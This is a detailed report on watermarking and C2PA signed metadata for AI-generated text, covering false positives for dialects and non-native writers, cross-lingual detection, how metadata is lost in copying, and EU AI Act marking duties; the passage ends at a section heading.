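Suppose a provider picks a key at random, and the key makes a quarter of the vocabulary green at each position. If someone who has never seen the key writes 200 tokens, each token has a one in four chance of being green, whether they write Nigerian English or the English of a grammar textbook, so the text will contain about 50 green tokens, give or take six. A small vocabulary makes the writing more predictable to a language model, but it doesn't make the words more likely to be green.

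This argument treats every token as a separate draw and averages over all the keys the provider might have chosen. But people repeat themselves, and a provider typically checks everyone's text with the same key.

### Repeated phrases

If a text repeats a phrase, the detector gets the same result each time, and a simple detector counts every repetition as new evidence.

Suppose a text has 200 scored tokens, made up of 20 phrases that each appear ten times. (A phrase here means a token together with the preceding tokens that determine its green list.) The usual formula assumes 200 independent draws, which gives a standard deviation of

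√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1 green tokens.

In fact there are only 20 independent draws, each worth ten tokens, so the standard deviation is

10 × √(20 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 19.4.

The true spread is √10 times the assumed one, so a reported z of 4 is really about 1.3. The false positive rate is about 10%, instead of the 3 in 100,000 that the detector's operator expects. A direct count gives the same result. A z of 4 requires 75 green tokens, and reaching that number takes eight green phrases out of 20, which happens by chance about one time in ten.

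Milder repetition can also cause false positives. If one combination of tokens, such as the line break and dash that start each item in a list, appears 20 times in an otherwise varied text of 200 tokens, the false positive rate at z = 4 is about 1%. Learners who rely on a few memorised linking phrases might repeat themselves more than other writers, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do so enough to affect a detector.

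Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, showed that the problem occurs in ordinary text. Earlier papers had checked false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages, each with ten keys, for a total of a million tests per version of the detector. False positives were much more common than the formula predicted. One unmarked article, about a genus of insects, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it kept repeating the same formatting tokens.

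A wider context reduced the errors because longer phrases repeat less often. But the researchers estimated that reliable p-values would need a context width far above eight, which would make the watermark very easy to destroy by editing.

To correct this, the researchers counted each combination of context and token only once. In the example above, the detector would then have 20 pieces of evidence and need 13 green phrases to reach a z of 4. The chance of that is about 1 in 5,400, which is far better than one in ten but still about six times the rate that the formula predicts, because a bell curve is a poor approximation for so few pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore replaced the bell curve with the exact distribution of the score. With both changes, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones for every context width except zero, where they were still slightly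 too high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a smaller version of the same effect. Their uncorrected detector flagged slightly more unmarked text than its p-values implied, and ignoring repeated phrases fixed this. The correction needn't weaken detection much, since a repeated phrase is usually predictable and so carries little of the watermark.

### Phrases that a whole group shares

Counting each phrase once handles repetition within a text, but writers of the same dialect also share phrases with each other. Suppose ten combinations of tokens appear in nearly every text in a certain dialect. On average 2.5 of them would be green, but about 8% of keys would make five or more green. If a key made five green, the z-score of a 200-token text in that dialect would be about 0.4 higher on average. A threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts would then flag about 2.7% of unmarked texts in that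 dialect.

One key might disadvantage writers whom another favours, so the error averages out over keys, but this doesn't help people whose texts a school checks with only one key. A provider could check for this by running the detector on human writing in each dialect, and change the key if one group's scores were too high.

The risk is greater with a fixed green list, where a common word is green in every context or in none. *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) gives an extreme case from Tamil. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has few whole Tamil words in its vocabulary, so it often breaks a single character into several pieces, and many characters share the same pieces. With Llama 3's tokenizer, one such piece made up 21.5% of the tokens in the paper's Tamil texts.

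If half the vocabulary is on a fixed green list and this piece is green, an average unmarked Tamil text will be about 61% green. Its z-score will be about 3.0 at 200 tokens and about 4.3 at 400, and the second score is above the usual threshold. False alarms therefore become more likely as the text gets longer, although more text normally makes a detector more reliable. If the piece is red, the scores will be too low by the same amount, and the detector will miss many watermarked texts.

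Mohamed and Gubri correct for this by replacing the assumed share of green tokens with one measured on human writing. For each language, they run the detector with the provider's key on 500 human texts and use the share of green tokens as the baseline. The same method would work for a dialect if the operator had enough examples and knew which baseline to apply to a given text.

The fixed-list watermark has been tested once on non-native English. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) reports that the TOEFL essays from the classifier study scored well below the detector's threshold. This is encouraging, but the threshold was a z-score of 6, which unwatermarked text would exceed about once in a billion times if scores followed a bell curve. The 91 essays could have scored well above what chance predicts without being flagged.

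Some schemes detect the watermark with a neural network trained on marked and unmarked text. The independence argument doesn't cover these schemes, because the network can respond to style as well as to the key. Liang and colleagues, who built the WaterPark platform, found one of these detectors more prone to false positives than the standard green list. The same detector produced many false alarms in tests by Luan and colleagues.

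No published study appears to have measured how often watermark detectors flag unmarked human writing in different dialects, or to have compared those rates for unedited essays by native and non-native writers. The test would be fairly easy to run because it requires only the detector and a collection of human texts. With 10,000 texts per dialect and a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a sound detector would flag about ten texts in each dialect, so 30 or 40 flags in one of them would stand out.

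### Missed watermarks in other languages

Detectors can also miss more watermarked texts from some social groups than from others. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) predicted this because groups tend to use different kinds of text and different languages, and a watermark is weaker where the model has less choice of words (lower entropy).

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six watermarks on three open models in eleven languages. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unmarked text pooled across all the languages, as a company using one detector for all its users might do. In one part of the study, models trained to follow instructions gave answers of at most 200 tokens to questions written by native speakers. The table gives the results for two of the watermarks.

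| Watermark and model | Average detection | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, Mistral-NeMo-12B | 62.6% | 38.6% |
| Green list, Gemma-3-4B | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| Green list, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9% | 51.0% |
| SynthID-Text, Mistral-NeMo-12B | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-3-4B | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| SynthID-Text, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 79.2% |

The language in which detection was weakest varied with the watermark and the model, and English wasn't always among the best. A watermark designed to survive translation detected 82% of Hindi texts from one model but only 17% of English ones. Differences between languages tended to follow language families, though six of the eight families in the study had only one language each.

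The shared threshold sometimes made the detector fail badly. With the fixed green list on the basic version of Gemma, the detector found none of the watermarked texts in any language, although the AUC was 0.986. Gemma sometimes continued a text in the wrong language, and some of this unmarked text scored so high that it pushed the threshold from 4.5 to 14.1. When the researchers removed the wrong-language text, the detector found 98.7% of the watermarks.

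The poor results on instruction-trained models are probably due mainly to a weaker signal. Nemecek and colleagues blame thresholds for most of them, but in their tests, giving each language its own threshold raised average detection by less than five percentage points in 14 of the 18 combinations of watermark and model.

The study doesn't show how often human writing in each language would trigger a false alarm, because its unmarked texts also came from language models. Using the same threshold for every language could easily hide a high false alarm rate in one of them. If a sample were split equally among eleven languages and all the false alarms came from one, an overall rate of 1% would mean a rate of 11% for that language. A provider that tested its detector only on English wouldn't notice a high rate in another language.

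Smaller tests also found that detection varied by language, but the hardest languages differed between tests. Meta's *TextSeal* paper reports the strongest detection in Arabic and Chinese and the weakest in Japanese, at 51%. The paper attributes the Japanese result partly to lower entropy in East Asian scripts, which is hard to reconcile with the strong result for Chinese. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model reworded Wikipedia passages to add a watermark. When detection was equally strong, the Spanish, French and Russian passages lost more of their meaning than the English ones. This may be because the software that measured meaning worked better in English.

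OpenAI's watermark will need adjustment too. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) spoke to Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper article on the launch. Li said that the method should in principle work in any language, but that settings tuned on English can't be applied directly to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistical patterns. OpenAI would have to retune the entropy budget, among other settings. Its published detection rates for psychology text may therefore be a poor guide to the watermark's performance on Chinese.

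### Translation into less common languages

Some designers have tried to make watermarks survive translation. They group words with the same meaning, such as "house", "maison" and "casa", and make the whole group green or red, so that a translated word keeps its colour.

Mohamed and Gubri found that this works poorly outside the most widely used languages. A group can include a word only if it is a single token, and tokenizers have few such tokens for languages that were rare in their training data. In Hebrew, as few as 0.13% of dictionary words are single tokens.

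Researchers watermarked 500 English texts and translated them into 17 languages with Google Translate. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate for the standard green list, for two schemes that group words by meaning (X-KGW and X-SIR), and for the researchers' own method, STEAM.

| Translated into | Green list | X-KGW | X-SIR | STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22% | 28% | 15% | 58% |
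| Hindi | 12% | 19% | 6% | 64% |
| Japanese | 11% | 16% | 10% | 50% |
| Bengali | 7% | 18% | 6% | 60% |
| Tamil | 8% | 17% | 5% | 50% |

X-SIR did worse than the standard green list in several languages, including French and Tamil. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) also found that X-SIR's results after translation varied more between languages than the green list's.

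STEAM changes only the detector, not the watermark. It translates the suspect text into up to 20 languages, chosen from 133, and keeps the highest watermark score. If the text began as watermarked English, translating it back into English restores many of the original words and so part of the watermark.

Twenty independent tests that each flagged 1% of unmarked texts would together flag 18% of them, so the operator has to set the threshold using unmarked texts put through the same search. STEAM also needs a translator for every language, and its designers didn't intend it to detect paraphrased text. It still missed 34% to 54% of the translated texts, but it removed most of the disadvantage for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.

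### A true mark and a false accusation

Even when a detector correctly finds a watermark, the person reading the result can be wrong about who wrote the text, for instance when a student wrote an essay and used a model only to translate or correct it.

In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small open models edit 8,884 TOEFL essays by non-native writers and 385 essays by native speakers, adding a watermark as they edited. The instructions ranged from fixing only spelling and grammar to expanding the essay. In the main tests, which used the Gumbel-max watermark, 4% of the unedited essays had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 5% expected by chance. After a model had corrected only the spelling and grammar, 25.5% of essays had a p-value below 0.05.

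When given the same instruction to correct the essays, the models changed more in those by non-native writers and so left a stronger watermark in them. Xie calls such patterns "digital accents" in *Silent Discrimination*, the outline of a related project.

Non-native writers are also likely to ask for correction more often. Suppose all the students at a school write their own essays, and a model then corrects the essays of 60% of the non-native writers and 10% of the native ones. If the detector flags 25.5% of corrected essays and 4% of the rest, it will flag about 17% of the non-native writers and 6% of the native ones. The gap would be larger if corrected essays by non-native writers carried a stronger watermark.

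If a teacher allows correction but forbids other AI help, the useful comparison is with essays that a model has corrected. Xie and colleagues propose collecting *n* such essays and calculating

(1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1),

where *k* is the number whose watermark is at least as strong as the new essay's. If two of 99 corrected essays have a watermark that strong, the result is 3%, and a teacher who accepts a 5% false positive rate would flag the new essay.

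The method works only if the collection resembles the student's own writing. When the collection held all 385 essays by native writers and only five by non-native writers, the method wrongly flagged 12.7% of the essays by non-native writers who had followed the rules, more than twice the 5% target. Using only essays by non-native writers would avoid this, but a small class may not have enough of them. With 15 essays, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, so the method could not flag any essay at the 5% level.

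Xie and colleagues therefore combined the two groups and gave more weight to essays whose scores were typical of non-native writers. With five non-native essays in the collection, this reduced the false positive rate from 12.7% to between 6.4% and 9.7%, depending on how they calculated the weights. The teacher would need to know each student's first language and judge the same score differently for different students, which many schools would find hard to defend. The method also missed many small breaches. With a collection of 30 essays, it caught fewer than half of the cases in which the teacher allowed only grammar correction but the student also had the model fix awkward sentences.

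The two sets of essays also differed in topic, and a larger model might more closely follow an instruction to correct only grammar. The exact rates may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but a model will usually have more to correct in a learner's essay.

In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, OpenAI warned that watermarking could "stigmatize" non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. Calibrating a detector better on human writing can't remove this risk, because the model did produce the marked words.

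The usual reply is that a detector can report AI assistance instead of authorship. Anthropic, for example, says that marked text may only have been "processed" by Claude. Li told Fan that such watermarks can't distinguish AI authorship from AI polishing, and the article recommends using a result only to start a human review.

Such wording is accurate, but it would prevent some false accusations only if schools and employers accept AI assistance. A report of assistance is still an accusation where the rules forbid any AI help. If the rules allow correction, a student who had a model write the whole essay can say that it only corrected a draft, and the watermark can't show whether that is true. The teacher would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay.

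## C2PA signed metadata and how text loses it

Provenance metadata can record what a watermark can't, such as when someone used a model and whether it wrote the text or only corrected it. But the metadata is attached to a file, and people often share text by copying the words out of the file, which leaves the metadata behind.

### How a C2PA manifest works

Each record in the C2PA standard is a manifest, also known as a Content Credential. OpenAI adds manifests to PDFs exported from its supported tools.

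Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a short history of a town and exports it as a PDF. The software creates the manifest in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They can include which program created the file and whether an AI model was involved.
2. It runs the file's contents through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number, and stores the result as another assertion. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a number of 256 bits. The calculation skips the manifest itself.
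3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It adds a certificate that identifies the signer and, if possible, a time stamp from an independent service. Certificates expire, and the time stamp shows that this one was still valid when the software used it.

To check the PDF, a reader's software verifies the signature and certificate, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. C2PA keeps a list of organisations it trusts to issue certificates. In this example, the certificate would identify OpenAI, not the user. OpenAI says its provenance signals contain nothing about the user or the prompt.

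While the manifest is intact, any change to the protected contents is detectable. If even one comma changes, the chance that the new hash matches the old one is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Someone could write the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature, and making a new one in OpenAI's name would require OpenAI's private key. The false positive rate is therefore close to zero, because a file unrelated to OpenAI will almost never pass as one that OpenAI signed.

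### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature makes tampering with the statements detectable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true. The C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) limits the check to whether the statements are correctly formed, belong to the file and haven't been tampered with.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed how easily a valid manifest can mislead. They generated 500 images with an AI model, added an invisible watermark and signed them with a manifest that mentioned only editing in a photo program. They didn't have to break any cryptography, only leave out the field for AI origin, which the standard doesn't require. They used certificates they had issued themselves, so software that follows C2PA's trust list wouldn't have trusted the signer. But a trusted editing program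 could sign the same incomplete record if it had no information about the image's origin.

The same could happen with text if someone pasted a ChatGPT answer into a word processor that signs its documents. The manifest might then record only that a person edited the document.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the manifest against the watermark. Their method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This would work less well for text because false positives would be more common. Their image watermark holds 256 bits, and an unmarked image has less than a one in a trillion chance of matching the required three quarters of them. OpenAI published its text detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. At that setting, about one in a hundred human-written documents with honest manifests would appear to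 contradict them.

Like a watermark, even an accurate manifest may not show whether ChatGPT wrote an essay or only corrected a student's draft. But the standard allows a manifest to list "ingredients", which a C2PA (2025) explainer describes as records of the material that went into a file, such as an earlier version or the prompt. If the manifest listed the student's draft as an ingredient and the correction as an edit, a teacher could see what the model had contributed. However, the provider would have to record the draft, and the student might not want to share it.

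A missing manifest, like a missing watermark, doesn't show that a person wrote a text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

### From a PDF to a web page

If the person who exported the town history emails the PDF to a colleague, the attachment is an exact copy of the file, so the manifest stays intact and still passes the check.

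The colleague then copies one paragraph into a new email, and the metadata is lost. The clipboard holds the words and perhaps their formatting, but the manifest stays in the PDF. Neither the sender nor the recipient gets a warning, and the email looks just like one the colleague typed.

If the colleague instead converts the whole PDF to a Word document, the converter creates a new file with different contents. Most converters won't copy the manifest, and a copied one would fail validation because its hash wouldn't match the new file. A converter that supports C2PA could write a new manifest and list the PDF as its source, which would preserve the history.

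Finally, the colleague pastes the paragraph from the email into a website. The text has already lost its metadata. The website could sign its own page, but the new manifest would include the paragraph's origin in ChatGPT only if someone supplied that information. If the site offered the original PDF as an unaltered download, that file would keep its manifest.

### Hiding a manifest in plain text

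C2PA's 2025 explainer listed text among the formats that couldn't hold a manifest, so the manifest had to be stored elsewhere. That changed with version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) says adds support for plain text documents.

The method uses variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally select a variant of the character before them, such as the colour version of an emoji. There are 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte. The software encodes the whole manifest this way and adds it to the end of the text.

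Storing the manifest as invisible characters makes the text much longer, though it looks the same. One example manifest in the C2PA specification is 4,213 bytes, which would become 4,213 invisible characters, about seven times the number of visible characters in a 100-word paragraph. A website that limits the length of a post might reject the text.

According to its documentation, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, removes the hidden characters and converts accented letters to a standard form before hashing the visible text. The manifest can therefore survive when someone copies the whole text between programs, provided both keep the hidden characters.

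C2PA signed metadata is not well suited to the way people usually reuse text. Changing a single word makes the hash check fail. Copying only the first half leaves the manifest behind, because it sits at the end. If someone pastes the whole paragraph between a greeting and a signature in an email, a check of the full email also fails, because the hash covered only the paragraph. If someone combines two signed answers in one document, Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* treats the result as an error because it contains more than one manifest.

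When the text no longer matches the hash in its manifest, the manifest proves little, because anyone can copy the hidden characters from a ChatGPT answer and paste them after a person's essay. A careful checker therefore has to ignore it. Removing a manifest on purpose is just as easy. Encypher's software, which reads the manifest, also returns a copy of the text without it.

C2PA's method also uses valid Unicode characters in a way the standard doesn't allow, as Constable and Hadley (2026) point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode. They accept that the design is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. But Unicode has already abandoned or discouraged several earlier attempts to store metadata in invisible characters.

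According to the library's documentation, the C2PA specification says this method should be used only where no other embedding method is feasible. Version 2.4 offers two alternatives. Software can put the manifest, or a link to it, in a visible comment for source code and similar formats, or in the page's code for web pages. Both keep the record with the file or page, so a reader who copies a paragraph from the web page does not copy the record.

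OpenAI says its text watermark adds no hidden characters. Anthropic also plans to watermark generated text and to add signed metadata to files that support it.

Hidden manifests also raise privacy concerns. A person who forwards a paragraph may not know that it contains a record of when and how someone made it, including a name if the signer added one. C2PA encourages software makers to let creators control what the record includes. Replacing the manifest with a link makes the text shorter, but whoever runs the linked server can then see that someone is checking the text. C2PA calls this the "phone home" problem and recommends that software look for a separate manifest file stored alongside the original.

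### Looking text up in a registry

Another option is to store the record in a registry, where copying the text can't destroy it. However, the right entry is hard to find from the text alone.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which an image's watermark contains a short identifier, and a ledger links that identifier to the signed manifest. To check the match, the software calculates a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents what the image shows, and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they differ too much, the software rejects the match, because someone may have copied the watermark from another image.

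The text watermarks in ChatGPT and Claude can't link a text to its C2PA manifest, because their detectors report whether a watermark is present but don't return an identifier that leads to a particular manifest.

A text registry therefore has to search by content. The simplest version stores a hash of every answer the model writes. It can match an exact copy, even one too short for watermark detection, but fails if a single comma changes. A fingerprint based on meaning can still match after much heavier editing, and the retrieval system of Krishna and colleagues detected most paraphrases this way.

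A large provider would have to store far more than the 15 million passages in that test, and each additional passage raises the chance of a false match. If an unrelated text had a one in a billion chance of matching any given passage, a search through 10 billion passages would produce ten false matches on average. C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found through a fingerprint.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about images, audio and video. They found that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results and are expensive to store at scale. They still consider fingerprints useful for investigators who can examine each match by hand.

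A registry is also worse for privacy than a watermark, which doesn't require the provider to store any text. The registry would have to keep something from every conversation it covers, perhaps even after the user deletes the chat. Storing only fingerprints helps, but anyone allowed to search the registry could still check whether a particular text, such as a colleague's resignation letter, came from ChatGPT.

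Searching can also reveal the suspect text to whoever runs the registry. C2PA's lookup system lets the checker calculate the text's fingerprint locally and send only that. "Soft Redaction" proposes cryptographic proofs that could confirm a match without making the stored fingerprint public. C2PA doesn't run a central registry, so each operator sets its own privacy rules. The EU's code of practice makes fingerprinting and logging optional, according to the law firm Freshfields.

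### What happens to marked files online

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms preserve C2PA data. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it contained the data, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the data or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

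The news site Indicator ran two larger audits, which measured whether platforms labelled AI content, not whether they kept the metadata. In the first, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. The second, in March 2026, found improvement on every platform except Instagram.

| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | None kept the C2PA data |
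| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% labelled; best platform 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | 14% labelled on Instagram, about a third on TikTok, about half on YouTube, and 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

A missing label doesn't prove that the platform removed the metadata. Some platforms read C2PA data but don't show it to users, and Indicator found that Meta's AI tool didn't seem to add any. Platforms also look for different kinds of data. IPTC, a news industry standards body, notes in an article on the second audit that Pinterest recognised C2PA data from OpenAI but not from Google. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

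Users can also lose the metadata before they upload anything. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the metadata, while right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it. In a guide to AI labels, Indicator reports that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata.

No published audit appears to have tested whether social media platforms preserve C2PA metadata in text. Platforms usually strip metadata from a file because they make a smaller or compressed copy of it, which doesn't apply to a written post. But the result for text is probably worse, because people type or paste their posts, and pasted text has usually lost its metadata already, so the platform receives no manifest to preserve.

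PDFs and Word documents are closer to the files in the audits. A service that stores them unchanged would keep their manifests, but one that converts them for display could easily lose the manifests. It is harder to predict whether manifests encoded in invisible characters would survive, because each website has its own rules about which characters it accepts. Someone could test this with little effort by pasting the same signed paragraph into a few dozen popular services and checking whether the manifest is still intact.

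### Why providers use both

Metadata and watermarks fail for different reasons. The table's entries follow from how each method works, provided the original text was long and varied enough to carry a detectable watermark.

| What someone does | Metadata in a PDF | Manifest in invisible characters | Watermark in the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the PDF unchanged | Intact | Depends on how the PDF stores text | Intact |
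| Copies the whole text into an empty message | Lost | Usually intact | Intact |
| Copies it into a longer message | Lost | Hash fails | Intact but diluted |
| Changes one word | Hash fails, or lost on saving | Hash fails | Almost unchanged |
| Retypes the text exactly | Lost | Lost | Intact |
| Has another model paraphrase it | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost |

Ordinary copying and saving tend to remove metadata by accident, and usually remove all of it. A watermark survives copying but weakens as people rewrite the text.

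OpenAI says it combines watermarks and metadata where it can because of this difference and because metadata can hold more detail. For images, audio and video, Young and colleagues recommend linking the two so that the watermark leads to a stored copy of the signed manifest. For text, they warn that C2PA works only in limited cases, such as Office documents and PDFs, and that watermarks may have high error rates.

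For text, signed metadata mainly helps where a watermark is weak. A signature doesn't depend on length or entropy, so it works as well on a three-line proof or a table of figures as on a long essay. Suppose a provider signs and watermarks 1,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. When someone checks them, 300 are still in their original signed files and 700 are unedited copies without metadata. A watermark detector that finds 80% of unedited texts would find about 800 of the documents. Checking signatures as well would raise the total to 860, made up of all 300 signed files and 560 of the copies. If the documents were mathematical and the detector found only 20%, checking signatures would raise the total from 200 to 440.

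The signatures would add almost no false positives. But they wouldn't help identify a short answer that someone has copied out of its file, or a long one that another model has paraphrased. In both cases, the metadata is gone and the watermark is probably undetectable.

Signed records could also help people whom a detector wrongly flags. Young and colleagues recommend using provenance to certify authentic documents and their edit history. If a student's word processor signed and time-stamped successive drafts, the student could show how an essay developed over several days. The drafts would be useful evidence against a false accusation, but not proof, because the student could have typed in sentences from a chatbot on another screen.

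## The EU duty to mark AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

### Who has to mark text

A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) adds that this applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the system. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use their system's output in the EU, though use they couldn't foresee doesn't by itself create that duty. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret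 the Act with final authority.

The duty applies to systems, such as chatbots, not to the models inside them. A travel company that builds a chatbot on Claude and launches it under its own brand is the chatbot's provider. The company can rely on Anthropic's watermark, but it must still show that the mark meets the legal requirements. A company that builds on an OpenAI model and leaves the optional watermark off would need another way to comply.

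The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave older systems more time to comply with the marking and detection duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026. Nobody has to label content generated before August.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

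### Four requirements and a limit

The Act requires technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The European Commission explains the four terms roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** people can use the detection result to tell the provider's AI content from other content.
- **Reliable:** detection is accurate under normal conditions, across the kinds of content the system produces.
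- **Robust:** detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each one uses.

Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In the Commission's view, feasibility doesn't depend on an individual provider's resources, so a small company can't claim that a standard technique is infeasible just because it lacks the staff. But no provider has to use a technique that isn't yet available, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice, not experimental research.

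This limit matters for text because, in the comparison by Luan and colleagues, none of the six watermarks remained reliably detectable after a language model paraphrased the text. A provider whose watermark also fails after paraphrasing therefore probably hasn't broken the law. A provider whose watermark disappears after a few synonym changes would find that harder to justify, because other watermarks survive such changes. Providers must also update their methods as the state of the art improves.

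### Text that needs no mark

The marking duty doesn't apply when an AI system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. It also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations. The European Commission counts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning".

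It is unclear whether a rewrite that changes only the style, such as a chatbot making an email more formal, counts as standard editing. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that editing goes beyond the standard kind if it materially affects the meaning, style *or* intent. The Commission expects providers to assess such cases individually, which is hard for providers whose software handles millions of requests.

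The translation exemption also leaves a gap. Running a watermarked ChatGPT answer through a translation tool removes most of the watermark, and the tool's provider doesn't have to add a new one.

The duty excludes source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. It also excludes single words and captions, messages that only machines read, and some technical documents that stay inside a company. Providers may still mark more than they have to. Some users complained that Anthropic watermarks Claude's code, which EU law, as the Commission reads it, doesn't require.

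### The publisher's separate duty

Article 50(4) puts a different duty on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems. They must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. They don't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

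For this exception, the European Commission says a reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, not just proofread it quickly, while an editor must have the authority to change or reject it. But publishers that follow the EU's code of practice don't have to document the review of each article, so an outsider would have trouble proving that nobody checked one.

The labelling duty also excludes purely personal use, and the Commission's guidelines mention students who use AI to write their homework. These students have no duty under Article 50, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark the text. The table applies the two duties to some typical cases.

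| Case | Must the provider mark it? | Must the user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A news site publishes an AI-written election report that nobody has reviewed | Yes | Yes |
| An editor checks the same report and takes responsibility for it | Yes | No |
| A student hands in an AI-written essay | Yes | No |
| A chatbot summarises a private letter | Yes | No |
| A chatbot corrects the grammar in an email | No | No |
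| A chatbot translates a person's letter | No | No |
| A coding tool writes a program | No | No |

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can end up in text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. That article would still contain the watermark, but most readers have no way to check for it.

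### What the Code of Practice requires for text

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to make these general duties more specific. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) covers both providers and deployers. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

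Under the Code, text in a PDF, Word document or HTML file needs two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC says that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on screen, needs only a watermark, because the Code treats it as unable to carry metadata. C2PA can hide a manifest in such text using invisible characters, but changing a single word makes the manifest fail its check.

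Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of what their models write, but these aren't sufficient by themselves. AI-text classifiers and similar tools are optional under the Code because the drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

The Code requires no watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Its drafters chose this limit because current techniques have "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the limit to fall. Many emails, reviews and social media posts are shorter than this. The Commission's guidelines exclude only much shorter output, such as captions, so the Act still applies to a 100-word chatbot answer. But a provider that follows the Code can leave that answer unmarked, because the Code requires no metadata for free-form text either.

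#### Access to detectors

Providers must offer a free detector, which must normally be open to the public if the public may see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, however, Bontcheva and colleagues let providers restrict access to verified experts, because the results may be misleading. These experts include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction has no fixed end date but is meant to last only until more reliable detectors have become the state of the art.

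Some of the detector rules could help people accused of using AI. The result must be understandable and indicate whether it comes from metadata or a watermark. Users can request a signed copy with the time of the test and a hash of the text, which would show which version of an essay a school had checked. But the Code doesn't list accused students or writers among those who should get access.

The provider must delete the submitted text immediately after the check. The Commission's guidelines add that marking and detection shouldn't involve processing information about the content's creator. A provider would probably go against this guidance if it gave each customer a different watermark key to trace text back to them.

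#### Robustness tests without a pass mark

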